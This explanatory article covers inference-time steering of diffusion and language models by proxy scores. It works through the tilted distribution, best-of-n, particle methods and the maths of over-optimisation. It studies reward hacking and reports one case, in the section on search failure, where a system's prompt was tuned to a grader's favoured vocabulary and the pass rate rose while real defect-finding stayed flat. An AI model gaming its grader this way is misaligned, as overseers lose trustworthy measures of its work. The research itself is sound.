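# Steering Generative Models by a Proxy Score: Over-optimisation and the Choice of Metric

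## What it means to steer a model by a score

A generative model produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples in its training set. Steering changes a trained model's outputs by intervening during sampling, without changing the model's parameters. A second program scores each candidate output, and the sampling procedure favours candidates with high scores. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure. For example, a fluency score may stand in for whether a text is worth reading, or an aesthetic score for whether people will like a picture. Steering makes the score a less reliable substitute because the procedure selects the highest-scoring outputs, including some whose scores are mistakenly high.

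### Models as probability distributions

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution. Every possible output x has a probability p(x), and running the model draws one output at random according to those probabilities. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that researchers still use for comparison, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10^235 possible texts of 50 tokens. The probabilities depend on the sampler as well as the trained network, since settings such as the number of sampling steps change what comes out. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, therefore treat the model and its sampler together as one distribution. Steering changes the sampler and leaves the network as it is.

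Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens before it, and the sampler draws one. Diffusion models work on the whole output at once. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it over many steps until a picture remains. Text diffusion has two common versions, which *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues, 2026) compares. Masked diffusion starts from a row of blanks, fills in some at every step, and doesn't change a word once it is filled in. Uniform diffusion starts from random words and can keep replacing any of them until the last step.

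Diffusion suits steering because its outputs can be scored before they are finished. An autoregressive model halfway through a text has produced only the first half, which gives a scorer built for complete texts little information. A half-finished diffusion output already spans the full length, and the model can predict the finished version at any step. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, run off-the-shelf scorers on those predictions and drop weak candidates early.

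### The tilted distribution

What should a steered model produce? It could always return the single highest-scoring output, but then it would return the same thing every time. The usual target is milder. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as a bias towards preferred outputs that stays close to the original model. The formula is

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(x)\,\exp(\lambda\, r(x))$$

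where p(x) is the base model's probability for the output x, r(x) is the reward (the score), and Z is whatever constant makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted distribution. The number λ is the reward strength, and it sets how heavily the score counts against the base model's own preferences. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, a tutorial on the subject, label the first factor "naturalness" and the second "high functionality". They write exp(r/α) in place of exp(λr), so their α is simply 1/λ.

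Suppose someone wants a sentence for a ferry timetable, and a small model can produce only three sentences. The probabilities, rewards and quality ratings below are invented. The reward is a crude fluency score, and the quality rating is the mark out of ten that a careful reader would give.

| Sentence | Base probability | Reward r | Quality | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
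| Ferry the leaves at nine except Sundays. | 0.50 | 0 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| The ferry leaves at nine, except on Sundays. | 0.45 | 1 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| It is what it is. | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

At λ = 1 the multipliers exp(λr) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.50, 1.22 and 0.37, which add up to 2.09. Dividing each product by 2.09 gives the probabilities in the table. At λ = 3 the multipliers are 1, 20.1 and 403, and the products are 0.50, 9.04 and 20.17, which add up to 29.71. A sentence that the base model produced one time in twenty now appears about two times in three.

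At λ = 0, the formula leaves the base model unchanged. As λ grows without limit, all the probability gathers on the highest-scoring output, which is an extreme case of mode collapse, the shrinking of a generator's outputs to a few similar ones. An output with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability however well it scores, so steering can only re-weight outputs the model could already produce. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because dividing by Z cancels it. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so a value of λ means little without the range of the score. For example, λ = 10 changes the output probabilities a lot if the score runs from −2 to 2, but hardly at all if it runs from 0 to 0.01.

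How far has the tilt moved the model? The standard measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which for a new distribution q and a base distribution p is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q puts weight where p had little. For the ferry sentences, with natural logarithms, it is 0.20 at λ = 1 and 1.59 at λ = 3. The exponential comes from a trade-off that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*: among all distributions, the tilted distribution has the highest average reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the base model. A larger λ therefore reduces the penalty for moving away from the base model.

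Z is a short sum for three sentences but can't be computed for 10^235 texts, so real samplers only approximate the tilted distribution. They draw several candidates and favour those with high scores, either once at the end (best-of-n) or repeatedly during generation (particle methods).

### Proxy reward, true objective and over-optimisation

The reward column in the table is the proxy reward, the computable score that the sampler is designed to raise. The quality rating is the true objective, what people want from the output. Ideally the two would be the same, but the sampler has access only to the proxy reward. Averaged over the three sentences, the proxy reward rises from 0.55 in the base model to 0.94 at λ = 1 and 1.66 at λ = 3, while quality rises from 5.65 to 6.33 and then falls to 4.15. Mild steering improved quality mostly by suppressing the garbled sentence. Strong steering reduced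 quality because it filled the output with a fluent sentence that is useless to people waiting for a ferry.

The second stage is over-optimisation, which means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true objective stops improving and begins to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully in language models. They linked it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Many authors call this reward hacking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a working test for it, which is whether the proxy rises from one optimisation step to the next while an independent assessment of the task falls.

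Whether steering by an imperfect proxy does harm depends on where the proxy's errors lie. Wahi points out that a score which is wrong by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because it ranks outputs exactly as the true objective would. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Steered Not Stirred*. They prove that the change in the average true objective equals the covariance, under the base model, between the true objective and an output's tilt weight, which is the ratio of its tilted probability to its base probability. Steering therefore helps when better outputs tend to have larger tilt weights, and harms when worse outputs do. At λ = 3 the tilt weights of the three ferry sentences are 0.03, 0.68 and 13.6, and the largest belongs to the sentence with the lowest quality. The covariance is −1.50, which equals the change in average quality from 5.65 to 4.15.

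Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with a failure of search. Suppose the sampler aims at λ = 3 but draws only one candidate each time. It will nearly always return one of the first two sentences, so the proxy reward will stay around 0.55 and quality will not change. This sampler has failed to find the high-scoring sentences. More candidates or a better search method will raise its score, whereas better search makes over-optimisation worse. In a middle case, the score rises but quality does not change. Wahi reports an example from a deployed system graded by another language model. After a revised prompt adopted vocabulary the grader favoured, the pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

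### The measures

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where each term is the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Take "the cat slept", count each word as one token, and suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.2, "cat" after "the" 0.1, and "slept" after "the cat" 0.05. The product is 0.001, its cube root is 0.1, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 10. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. If the last word is "evaporated", with a probability of 0.00005, the perplexity is 100. Lower counts as better, so a sampler that steers by perplexity uses its negative, or the average log-probability, as the reward.

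Perplexity is used in two ways that are easy to confuse. The older measure, validation perplexity, is based on the probabilities that the model under test assigns to human text, and a low value means that the model fits that text well. This is hard to compute for diffusion models because a single text can arise through a huge number of denoising routes, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Franca and Tong explain that this sum becomes intractable as the length of the text and the number of steps grow. Researchers therefore use generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of the diffusion model's own output under a separate, fixed language model, typically a version of GPT-2. A low value means that the fixed model assigns the output high probability, which may not mean that the writing is good. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, attribute the measure's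 popularity to its simplicity and to how little computation it needs, since it requires only samples and one pass through the fixed model.

An acceptability score is a classifier's probability that a sentence is grammatical. The classifier is usually trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced this corpus of 10,657 English example sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles. Most of the labels are the original linguists' own judgments. For example, "The gardener planted roses in the garden" is labelled acceptable and "many evidence was provided" unacceptable. When five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, they agreed with the labels 86.1% of the time on average, so even a classifier that matched every label would be reproducing somewhat debatable judgments. The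 corpus also leaves out unacceptable examples whose only fault is an implausible situation, such as Bill falling off a ladder "in an hour". Because the score measures only the grammar of individual sentences, a dull or false sentence can still get a top score.

Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 measure variety by the share of distinct single words, word pairs and word triples in the outputs. "It is what it is" has five words, three of them distinct, so its Dist-1 is 0.60. Three of its four word pairs are distinct (0.75), as are all three of its triples (1.00). Dist-1 and Dist-2 come from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, a study of chatbots that kept repeating stock phrases. In one experiment, four phrases, including "I don't know", made up 32% of all replies. That study divided the number of distinct pairs by the number of words, while Zekri and colleagues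 divide by the number of pairs, so small differences between published figures may come from the counting method. A high Dist value shows that the vocabulary is varied but not that the text makes sense, since a random list of words would score very well.

Any of these measures can serve as the reward or as a check on the result. A held-out metric is a measure used to evaluate the outputs but not to steer them. For example, acceptability is a held-out metric for texts whose sampler used only perplexity.

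### Why steer by a score at all

The main alternative to steering is fine-tuning, further training that builds the preference into the model's parameters. Fine-tuning requires access to the parameters, training data suited to the reward, and a lot of computation (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*). It usually has to be repeated when the preference changes. Steering keeps the base model fixed, and many steering methods accept a scorer whose inner workings are unknown. Singhal and colleagues steered an image model of 0.8 billion parameters with a score trained on human preferences, and it followed prompts more faithfully than a fine-tuned model of 2.6 billion. However, steering requires extra computation for every output, whereas fine-tuning requires most of its extra computation only once.

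The true objective is rarely practical to use as a reward. Human ratings are so expensive that Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a large reward model even in a study of how proxies fail. Sargood and colleagues make the same point about laboratory measurements of designed molecules. Steering also requires scores faster than any panel of readers could supply them. In their text experiments, Singhal and colleagues ran four candidates in parallel and re-selected among them 50 times during generation, which required about 200 scores for one 50-token text.

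Because the score is a separate part, an experimenter can replace it while keeping the sampler, the base model and the effort the same, and so test how much the result depends on the choice of score. The experimenter has to measure every steered version on every score, including those not used to steer it, since each version will naturally do well on the score used to steer it. The comparison also has to account for λ, because the same setting steers more strongly with a score that has a wide range than with one that has a narrow range.

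## How samplers turn a score into selection

Selecting repeatedly during generation, instead of once at the end, usually raises the reward faster for the same number of candidates. It also gives errors in the reward more chances to affect the result and leaves fewer distinct outputs.

### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

In best-of-n, the sampler draws n complete outputs from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. It has no λ, so n alone determines the pressure. With the ferry sentences, best-of-n returns the useless "It is what it is" whenever that sentence is among the draws. At n = 4 it returns the useless sentence in 19% of runs and the timetable sentence in 75%, and average quality rises from the base model's 5.65 to 7.3. At n = 22 it returns the useless sentence in 68% of runs, the same share as under the tilted distribution at λ = 3, and average quality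 falls to 4.3.

Soft best-of-n also draws n complete outputs, but it picks one at random, giving candidate i the probability

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\lambda r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\lambda r_j)}$$

At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the result is an ordinary sample from the base model. As λ grows, the method turns into best-of-n. If n grows while λ stays fixed, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution. With four draws, the sampler returns "It is what it is" at most 19% of the time, however large λ is, because it can only choose from what it has drawn. A small n therefore limits the damage from a faulty reward, along with the benefit from a good one.

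Suppose four candidates have rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. At λ = 1, the values of exp(λr) are 1.22, 1.35, 1.35 and 1.65, so the best candidate gets 30% of the weight, only slightly more than the 25% it would get if we chose at random. At λ = 10, the values are 7.4, 20.1, 20.1 and 148.4, and the best candidate gets 76%. Dividing all four rewards by ten while keeping λ = 10 would bring its share back to 30%.

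Real scores differ in spread by at least this much. A grammar classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, so at λ = 10 one candidate can have at most about 22,000 times the weight of another. If the reward is minus the perplexity, a fall in perplexity from 50 to 49 produces that ratio. If the reward is minus the logarithm of the perplexity, halving the perplexity multiplies the weight by 1,024. Singhal and colleagues used λ = 10 for all their text-quality rewards and for an image preference score, so the selection pressure may have differed widely between rewards.

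### Gradient guidance

Best-of-n spends most of its computation on outputs it throws away, which becomes a serious cost when good outputs are rare. Gradient guidance changes what the model draws in the first place. At each denoising step, an image diffusion model draws the next state from a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ². Guidance moves the centre to

$$\mu + \sigma^2\,\lambda\,\nabla r$$

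where ∇r, the gradient, is the direction in which a small change to the current state raises the reward fastest.

Selection can only favour outputs that the base model produces, whereas a gradient can push a picture towards one the model would rarely produce. Singhal and colleagues tested both methods on the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Gradient guidance raised ImageReward, the preference score that steered it, from 0.187 to 0.668, but most of that gain did not carry over to the other two measures. GenEval, a held-out test of whether a picture contains what the prompt asks for, rose only from 0.44 to 0.45, and a second preference score stayed at 0.245. Picking the best of four particles without gradients reached 0.898 on ImageReward and 0.54 on GenEval, and took 8 seconds instead of 20. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the gradient run produced only one picture per prompt.

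Gradients are harder to use with text because there is no small step from "ferry" to "boat". *Test-Time Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Pani, Ou and Li, 2025) temporarily replaces each discrete word choice with a smooth approximation, takes the gradient there and uses it to propose better candidates for a particle method. The approximation can introduce errors. According to *Debiasing Guidance for Discrete Diffusion with Sequential Monte Carlo*, guidance for discrete diffusion also tends to miss its target distribution. The paper adds a particle step to correct this and reports strong control with lower perplexity than guidance alone.

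### Feynman-Kac steering

Particle methods select during generation. Feynman-Kac steering, the version that Singhal and colleagues developed, takes its name from a formula in probability theory for averaging over weighted random paths. It starts k particles from noise or from blanks and then works as follows:

1. **Propose.** Each particle moves forward by one or more denoising steps, normally under the unmodified base model.
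2. **Score.** The scorer rates the finished output that the model currently predicts from each particle, and a function called a potential turns the rating into a weight.
3. **Resample.** The sampler draws k new particles from the existing k, with replacement and in proportion to the weights. Particles with high weights tend to appear several times and those with low weights tend to vanish.
4. **Repeat** until the outputs are complete.

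With the rewards from the earlier example and λ = 10, one resampling step leaves three copies of the best particle on average, and about a third of the time the best particle fills all four slots. At λ = 1, this happens less than 1% of the time.

Repeated selection makes the method much better than best-of-n at finding rare outputs. Singhal and colleagues tested this by steering MDLM, a small masked text diffusion model, towards toxic text, which it produces 0.3% of the time without steering. Best-of-8 raised the share to 3.7%, and repeated selection with eight particles raised it to 53.4%. A few particles can therefore reach outputs that would otherwise take hundreds of independent draws, so the limit that a small n places on best-of-n hardly applies here.

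In theory, an infinite number of particles would follow the tilted distribution exactly. The experiments mostly use four or eight, and in the text runs the sampler returns only the highest-scoring particle at the end. This final step adds best-of-n selection to the resampling, so the procedure is more selective than the formula for the tilted distribution suggests.

### Scoring an unfinished output

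The ideal score for an unfinished particle depends on all the ways in which it could end:

$$r_t(x_t) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda\, r(x_0)) \,\big|\, x_t\big]$$

Here x_t is the unfinished state, x_0 is the finished output, and the expectation is over the endings the base model might produce. The ideal score differs from the average reward. Suppose one half-written text is equally likely to end with a reward of 0 or 1, and another is certain to end with 0.7. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.7. The uncertain text's ideal score is 0.62 at λ = 1 but 0.93 at λ = 10, so under strong steering it should outrank the safe one. A sampler that ranks by average reward would be more likely to drop it.

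Samplers can't compute the expectation exactly, so they estimate it from one or more predicted endings. For images, the model predicts an average of the possible final pictures. For masked text, the sampler fills each blank separately by drawing from the model's probabilities for that position, so the words may not fit together. If the model is undecided between "the ferry leaves" and "the ferries leave", the sampler can produce "the ferry leave". A grammar scorer then gives a low score to a particle that would probably have ended as a grammatical sentence. Off-the-shelf scorers are also less reliable on these rough predictions than on the finished outputs they were trained on.

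The errors are largest early on, when there is little to predict from, and resampling makes them permanent because a dropped particle never returns. In the toxicity test with eight particles, Singhal and colleagues improved the estimates by predicting 16 endings per particle instead of 4. The share of texts labelled toxic rose from 53.4% to 64.7% under the steering classifier, but only from 48.3% to 51.7% under a held-out toxicity classifier. Much of the gain was therefore specific to the steering classifier.

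Selecting gently at first can also limit early mistakes. In *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors*, Hasan, Ohanesian and colleagues (2026) derive particle weights for a reward strength λ that changes during generation, so λ can start near zero and rise as the predictions improve. They rely on the base model's part of the formula to prevent over-optimisation and collapse. That part is still needed when λ rises gradually, because the final value of λ sets the target.

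### Difference, max and sum potentials

The sampler also needs a rule for spreading the reward over the resampling steps. The product of the potentials over the whole run must equal exp(λr) for the finished output, but many rules satisfy that condition. Singhal and colleagues compared three rules. The difference potential weights a particle by how much its predicted reward has changed since the last check, the max potential by its highest predicted reward so far, and the sum potential by the sum of its predicted rewards so far.

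In this example, two particles both start with a predicted reward of 0. Over three checks, particle A scores 1.8, 2.0 and 2.0, and particle B scores 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. The table uses λ = 1.

| Potential | Weight at each check | A's share of the weight at the third check | Ratio of A's weight to B's, all three checks multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | exp(λ × change since last check) | 35% | 1.8 |
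| Max | exp(λ × highest so far) | 65% | 30 |
| Sum | exp(λ × total so far) | 97% | 2,400 |

Under the difference potential, each gain in predicted reward counts once. This can look perverse at a single check. At the third check, for example, A has already reached 2.0, the maximum ImageReward score, so it cannot improve and gets less weight than B, although A is still ahead overall. Under the max potential, A's early success counts again at every check. The last potential then divides out the surplus, so in theory the target is still the tilted distribution. With four particles, this correction comes too late because B has probably been dropped by then, and the sampler can only reweight the particles that remain.

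This repeated counting explains why the max potential reduces variety more than the difference potential does at the same λ and number of particles, as Singhal and colleagues observed. The max potential also gave higher GenEval scores. With four particles on Stable Diffusion 2.1, its average score was 0.616, compared with 0.578 for the difference potential and 0.569 for the sum potential. With eight particles, its lead over the difference potential shrank from 0.038 to 0.020.

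### How copying reduces variety

Copies are identical at the moment of resampling and diverge only through the random steps that follow. A copy made early in generation has many such steps left. A copy made late has few, and in masked diffusion it also inherits every word already in place. Singhal and colleagues measured the effect in images by the average squared distance between pairs of final pictures, as represented by the image model CLIP. These are their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four particles and the difference potential:

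| Setting | Variety | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.316 | 0.441 |
| λ = 2, resampling spread over the run | 0.224 | 0.491 |
| λ = 10, resampling spread over the run | 0.105 | 0.526 |
| λ = 10, resampling mostly early | 0.144 | 0.481 |

GenEval scores rose with λ even though these runs did not use GenEval for steering, so the pictures did follow their prompts better, but variety fell by two thirds. The trade-off was worse with a larger model, SDXL, where going from λ = 2 to λ = 10 halved variety and raised GenEval only from 0.586 to 0.603.

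Samplers can also skip resampling when it isn't needed. The effective sample size, 1/Σw² for weights that add up to one, estimates how many particles still contribute. For the four rewards in the earlier example it is 3.9 at λ = 1 and 1.7 at λ = 10. The customary rule is to resample only when it falls below half the number of particles, so that small differences in score do not trigger copying. (Singhal and colleagues print the rule the other way round, probably by mistake.)

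Soft value-based decoding, a 2024 method, goes to the opposite extreme. At every step it draws k possible next states, selects one and makes k copies of it, so all the final outputs share the same history until the last step. As λ grows, this becomes best-of-n at every step, and the target distribution shrinks to the single highest-scoring output. A real run is still partly random because the k candidates are drawn at random, but each additional step of selecting the best one reduces that randomness.

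### Better samplers and over-optimisation

Later samplers follow the tilted distribution more closely. Whether this reduces over-optimisation depends on how the older sampler departed from that distribution. If it copied the same outputs too much or counted the reward too often, a better sampler restores variety that the distribution still has at the same λ. If it failed to find high-scoring outputs, a better sampler reaches over-optimisation sooner.

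Particle Gibbs sampling selects both during each generation pass and between passes. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models with Particle Gibbs Sampling*, run the whole generation several times. After each pass, the sampler keeps the complete path of the highest-scoring text, from blanks to finished words. That path takes part in every resampling step of the next pass, and new particles can branch off from it. The compute required is m × k × T × (1 + φ), for m passes, k particles, T denoising steps and φ predicted endings per particle.

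Under a fixed budget, adding particles helped most at first, and adding passes helped once the gains from particles had levelled off. With a budget of 64 particle runs, one pass of 64 particles produced toxic text 96.3% of the time, and four passes of 16 produced it 97.6% of the time. Adding particles was also generally a better use of computation than adding denoising steps. Particles and passes differed more in their effect on fluency, as measured by perplexity, than in reward. Adding particles made the perplexity of the toxic texts much worse, which Dang and colleagues interpret as reward hacking, while adding passes left it roughly unchanged.

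The comparison of particle Gibbs with Feynman-Kac steering uses a single pass, so it is weaker evidence about repeated passes than it seems. Particle Gibbs lost on toxicity at the smallest budget, 1.4% to 3.8%, but won at four times that budget, 91.1% to 39.8%. Repeated passes can't explain that gain, which most plausibly comes from how particle Gibbs predicts endings. It takes the most likely words instead of drawing at random, which gives biased but steadier scores.

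In the grammar results, the share of texts that the CoLA classifier accepted after one pass was 87.3% with 16 particles, 89.7% with 32 and only 78.7% with 256. The same classifier steered the sampler, so the proxy reward itself fell. Each figure appears to rest on about 300 texts, so chance could explain a difference of two or three points but is unlikely to explain one of nine. One possible cause is that the sampler selects partial texts by the scores of their predicted endings, which are a proxy for the final score. With 256 particles, it may find partial texts whose predicted endings score well but whose finished versions do not. Heavy copying could add to the fall by leaving few distinct texts for the final choice.

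In masked diffusion a wrong word normally stays, but iterative refinement can undo it. In *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the sampler masks some of the words again, lets the model refill them and compares the predicted rewards of the two versions. It always accepts the new version if its reward is higher, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(λ × the change in reward). At λ = 10, a new version that scores 0.1 lower is accepted 37% of the time, which keeps the search from settling too early.

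LLaDA, a text diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, produced acceptable grammar in 8.7% of texts when it used 32 tries as one round of 32 candidates, 85.3% with eight rounds of four, and 63.0% with 32 rounds of one. On MDLM, refinement at a single point early in generation gave 23.3% acceptable texts, while the same effort near the end gave 87.0%. This fits the view that early predictions are unreliable.

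These are large gains in reward, but the same classifiers steered and judged the toxicity, sentiment and grammar runs, and Lee and colleagues did not measure variety. Their sample texts give some reason for caution. Steered towards positive sentiment, a text that began with "The pizza" praised the food once and then moved on to gratitude for a partner and his hospitality. A small model like MDLM drifts off topic even without steering, so one text proves little. Steering LLaDA away from toxic text improved the classifier's score, but the model tended to finish the sentence as if quoting someone else, which a reader might not consider an improvement.

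Plain particle methods evaluate each particle using a single next step. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) improve this look-ahead by drawing M possible next steps for each particle, evaluating the particle by their average weight, and continuing from one of them. The "fully adapted" version draws these steps before it resamples, so if it selects a particle twice, it can give each copy a different continuation. This version helped most with long texts. When the reward covered 300 tokens, it produced toxic text 47% of the time, against 30% for the simpler nested version and 29% for the plain particle method.

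Yadala Chanchu and colleagues also found an error in the nested algorithm in Uehara and colleagues' tutorial. The weights include the expected future reward at each step but are not divided by the previous step's value, so the reward counts again at every step, much as it does under the max potential. Correcting the weights removes this unintended selection pressure, so in this case a better sampler should reduce over-optimisation at a given λ.

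In the main test, the nested sampler mostly acted as a stronger search, lowering perplexity to 42.3, compared with 49.0 for plain particles and 55.5 for best-of-n. The two baseline figures are the same as those Singhal and colleagues published for four samples. The nested sampler examined 32 candidates at each step, so part of its lead probably comes from extra computation. The comparison reports each score, perplexity or toxicity, only for texts steered by it, so it shows that the sampler raises whichever score it uses, but not how the text changes in other respects.

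## Why more selection can lower real quality, and where to stop

A stronger sampler finds higher-scoring outputs, but some score highly only because the scorer overrates them. Average quality rises as long as the good outputs outweigh the overrated ones. Whether quality later falls depends on where in the ranking the scorer's errors occur.

### The winner's curse

Suppose several companies bid for an oil field of unknown value, and each bids its estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is usually too high, so the winner overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Khalaf and colleagues apply it to best-of-n. The candidate with the top score tends to be better than the others, but its score also tends to overstate its quality.

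Suppose the quality of candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent random error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates then scores 2.18 above average, but its quality is only 1.09 above average because the other half of its lead is error. For the highest-scoring of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. The score overstates the gain by a factor of two, but quality keeps rising with the number of candidates.

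Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normally distributed errors. The share of the gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. Independent errors of this kind reduce how much selection improves quality, but they can't make quality fall.

Quality falls only if the scorer's errors get worse towards the top of the ranking. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the scorer's training data, the scorer may learn to reward length without limit. Selection then favours answers longer than any in the training data, even though the extra length no longer helps.

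### A proxy that fails only at the top

Let the proxy reward x take every value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. An output's proxy reward is then also its percentile, so an output with x = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the base model produces. Let the true reward be

$$x - x^{10}$$

The term x¹⁰ is the proxy's error, which is 0.001 at x = 0.5, 0.35 at x = 0.9 and 1 at x = 1. The true reward therefore rises with the proxy until x = 0.77, where it reaches 0.70, and then falls to zero at x = 1. The proxy ranks the lowest 77% of outputs in the correct order and the top 23% in reverse order.

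The largest of n draws has the probability density n xⁿ⁻¹, under which the average of xᵏ is n/(n+k). The average proxy reward under best-of-n is therefore n/(n+1), and the average true reward is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10}$$

The KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n−1)/n. This is exact here because the scores are continuously distributed, so two draws never tie. When draws can tie, for instance because the model can produce the same output twice, the formula gives only an upper bound.

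| n | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 3.17 |

Quality peaks at n = 3. At n = 10, the sampler does ten times the work of a single random draw, but its outputs are no better on average. Above n = 10, they are worse. The proxy reward and the KL divergence both rise smoothly through the peak, so neither shows where it is. Stopping when the proxy reward levels off is therefore not enough, because quality may start to fall before then, as Wahi notes.

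### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues consider samplers with one adjustable setting, such as n, where a higher setting raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the average true reward falls. In the example, it is n = 3.

They also state a theorem about the shape of the curve, with three conditions:

- **A steady shift up the ranking.** Whenever the setting rises, higher-scoring outputs must gain probability relative to lower-scoring ones.
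- **A smooth shift.** The proportional change in an output's probability must increase continuously with its proxy reward.
- **A bounded true reward.** Quality must have a maximum and a minimum, as it does when people rate outputs on a fixed scale.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. According to the theorem, the average true reward then either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once, which allows four regimes. The table gives an example of each, using a simple true reward and, again, a proxy reward x spread evenly between 0 and 1.

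| Regime | True reward | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | x | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Rise, then fall (reward hacking) | x − x¹⁰ | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | 1 − x + x¹⁰ | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Immediate fall | 1 − x | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The theorem is too broad as stated, because with a bounded true reward, average quality can change direction more than once as selection increases. For example, if the true reward is x − x¹⁰ + x¹⁰⁰, the last term adds a small group of excellent outputs at the very top of the proxy ranking. Best-of-n then averages 0.55 at n = 4, 0.45 at n = 26 and 0.58 at n = 100, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The proof relies on a result about how often a weighted average can change sign, which requires the averaged function to stay the same as the setting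 changes, but here the function depends on n. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking.

Khalaf and colleagues identify the regime from the slope of the true reward at the bottom and top of the ranking. If the reward rises at the bottom and falls at the top, its average should rise and then fall as n increases. This test can fail. The true reward 0.96 + 0.4x − x², where x is the position in the ranking from 0 (bottom) to 1 (top), has those slopes, but its average drops from 0.83 at n = 1 to 0.73 at n = 2 and keeps dropping. The reward peaks at the 20th percentile, so even a single random draw is usually past the peak.

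A real scorer can be wrong in different ways at different points in its ranking. A single rise or fall in quality therefore doesn't prove whether stronger selection would be safe or harmful.

### Where the errors lie

An imperfect proxy does not always lower real quality. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, so the proxy's errors matter only when they change that ranking. Adding a constant to the true reward does not change which output is selected. Neither does squaring the reward if it is always positive, even though the resulting errors vary from output to output. Squaring would still change the tilted distribution, which depends on the gaps between scores.

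Even then, the size of the largest error is a poor predictor of the outcome. Wahi shows this with an exact calculation for a model that can produce only five outputs, labelled a to e.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Proxy A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Proxy B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

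Both proxies overrate one bad output by 0.9. Proxy A overrates e, which the model produces once in 200 draws, and proxy B overrates a, which makes up half of all draws. Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-n raises it to 0.68 at n = 8, because eight draws are more likely to include the excellent output c than e. The average then falls towards 0.10 as n grows and e is selected more often. Under proxy B, drawing just two candidates cuts the average to 0.18.

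Proxy B's error is more damaging and also easier to detect. Anyone who checked proxy B on a handful of ordinary outputs would see that it overrates half of them. Proxy A would look accurate in the same check, with a root-mean-square error of 0.13. Its worst errors would appear only under strong selection or in a very large test set.

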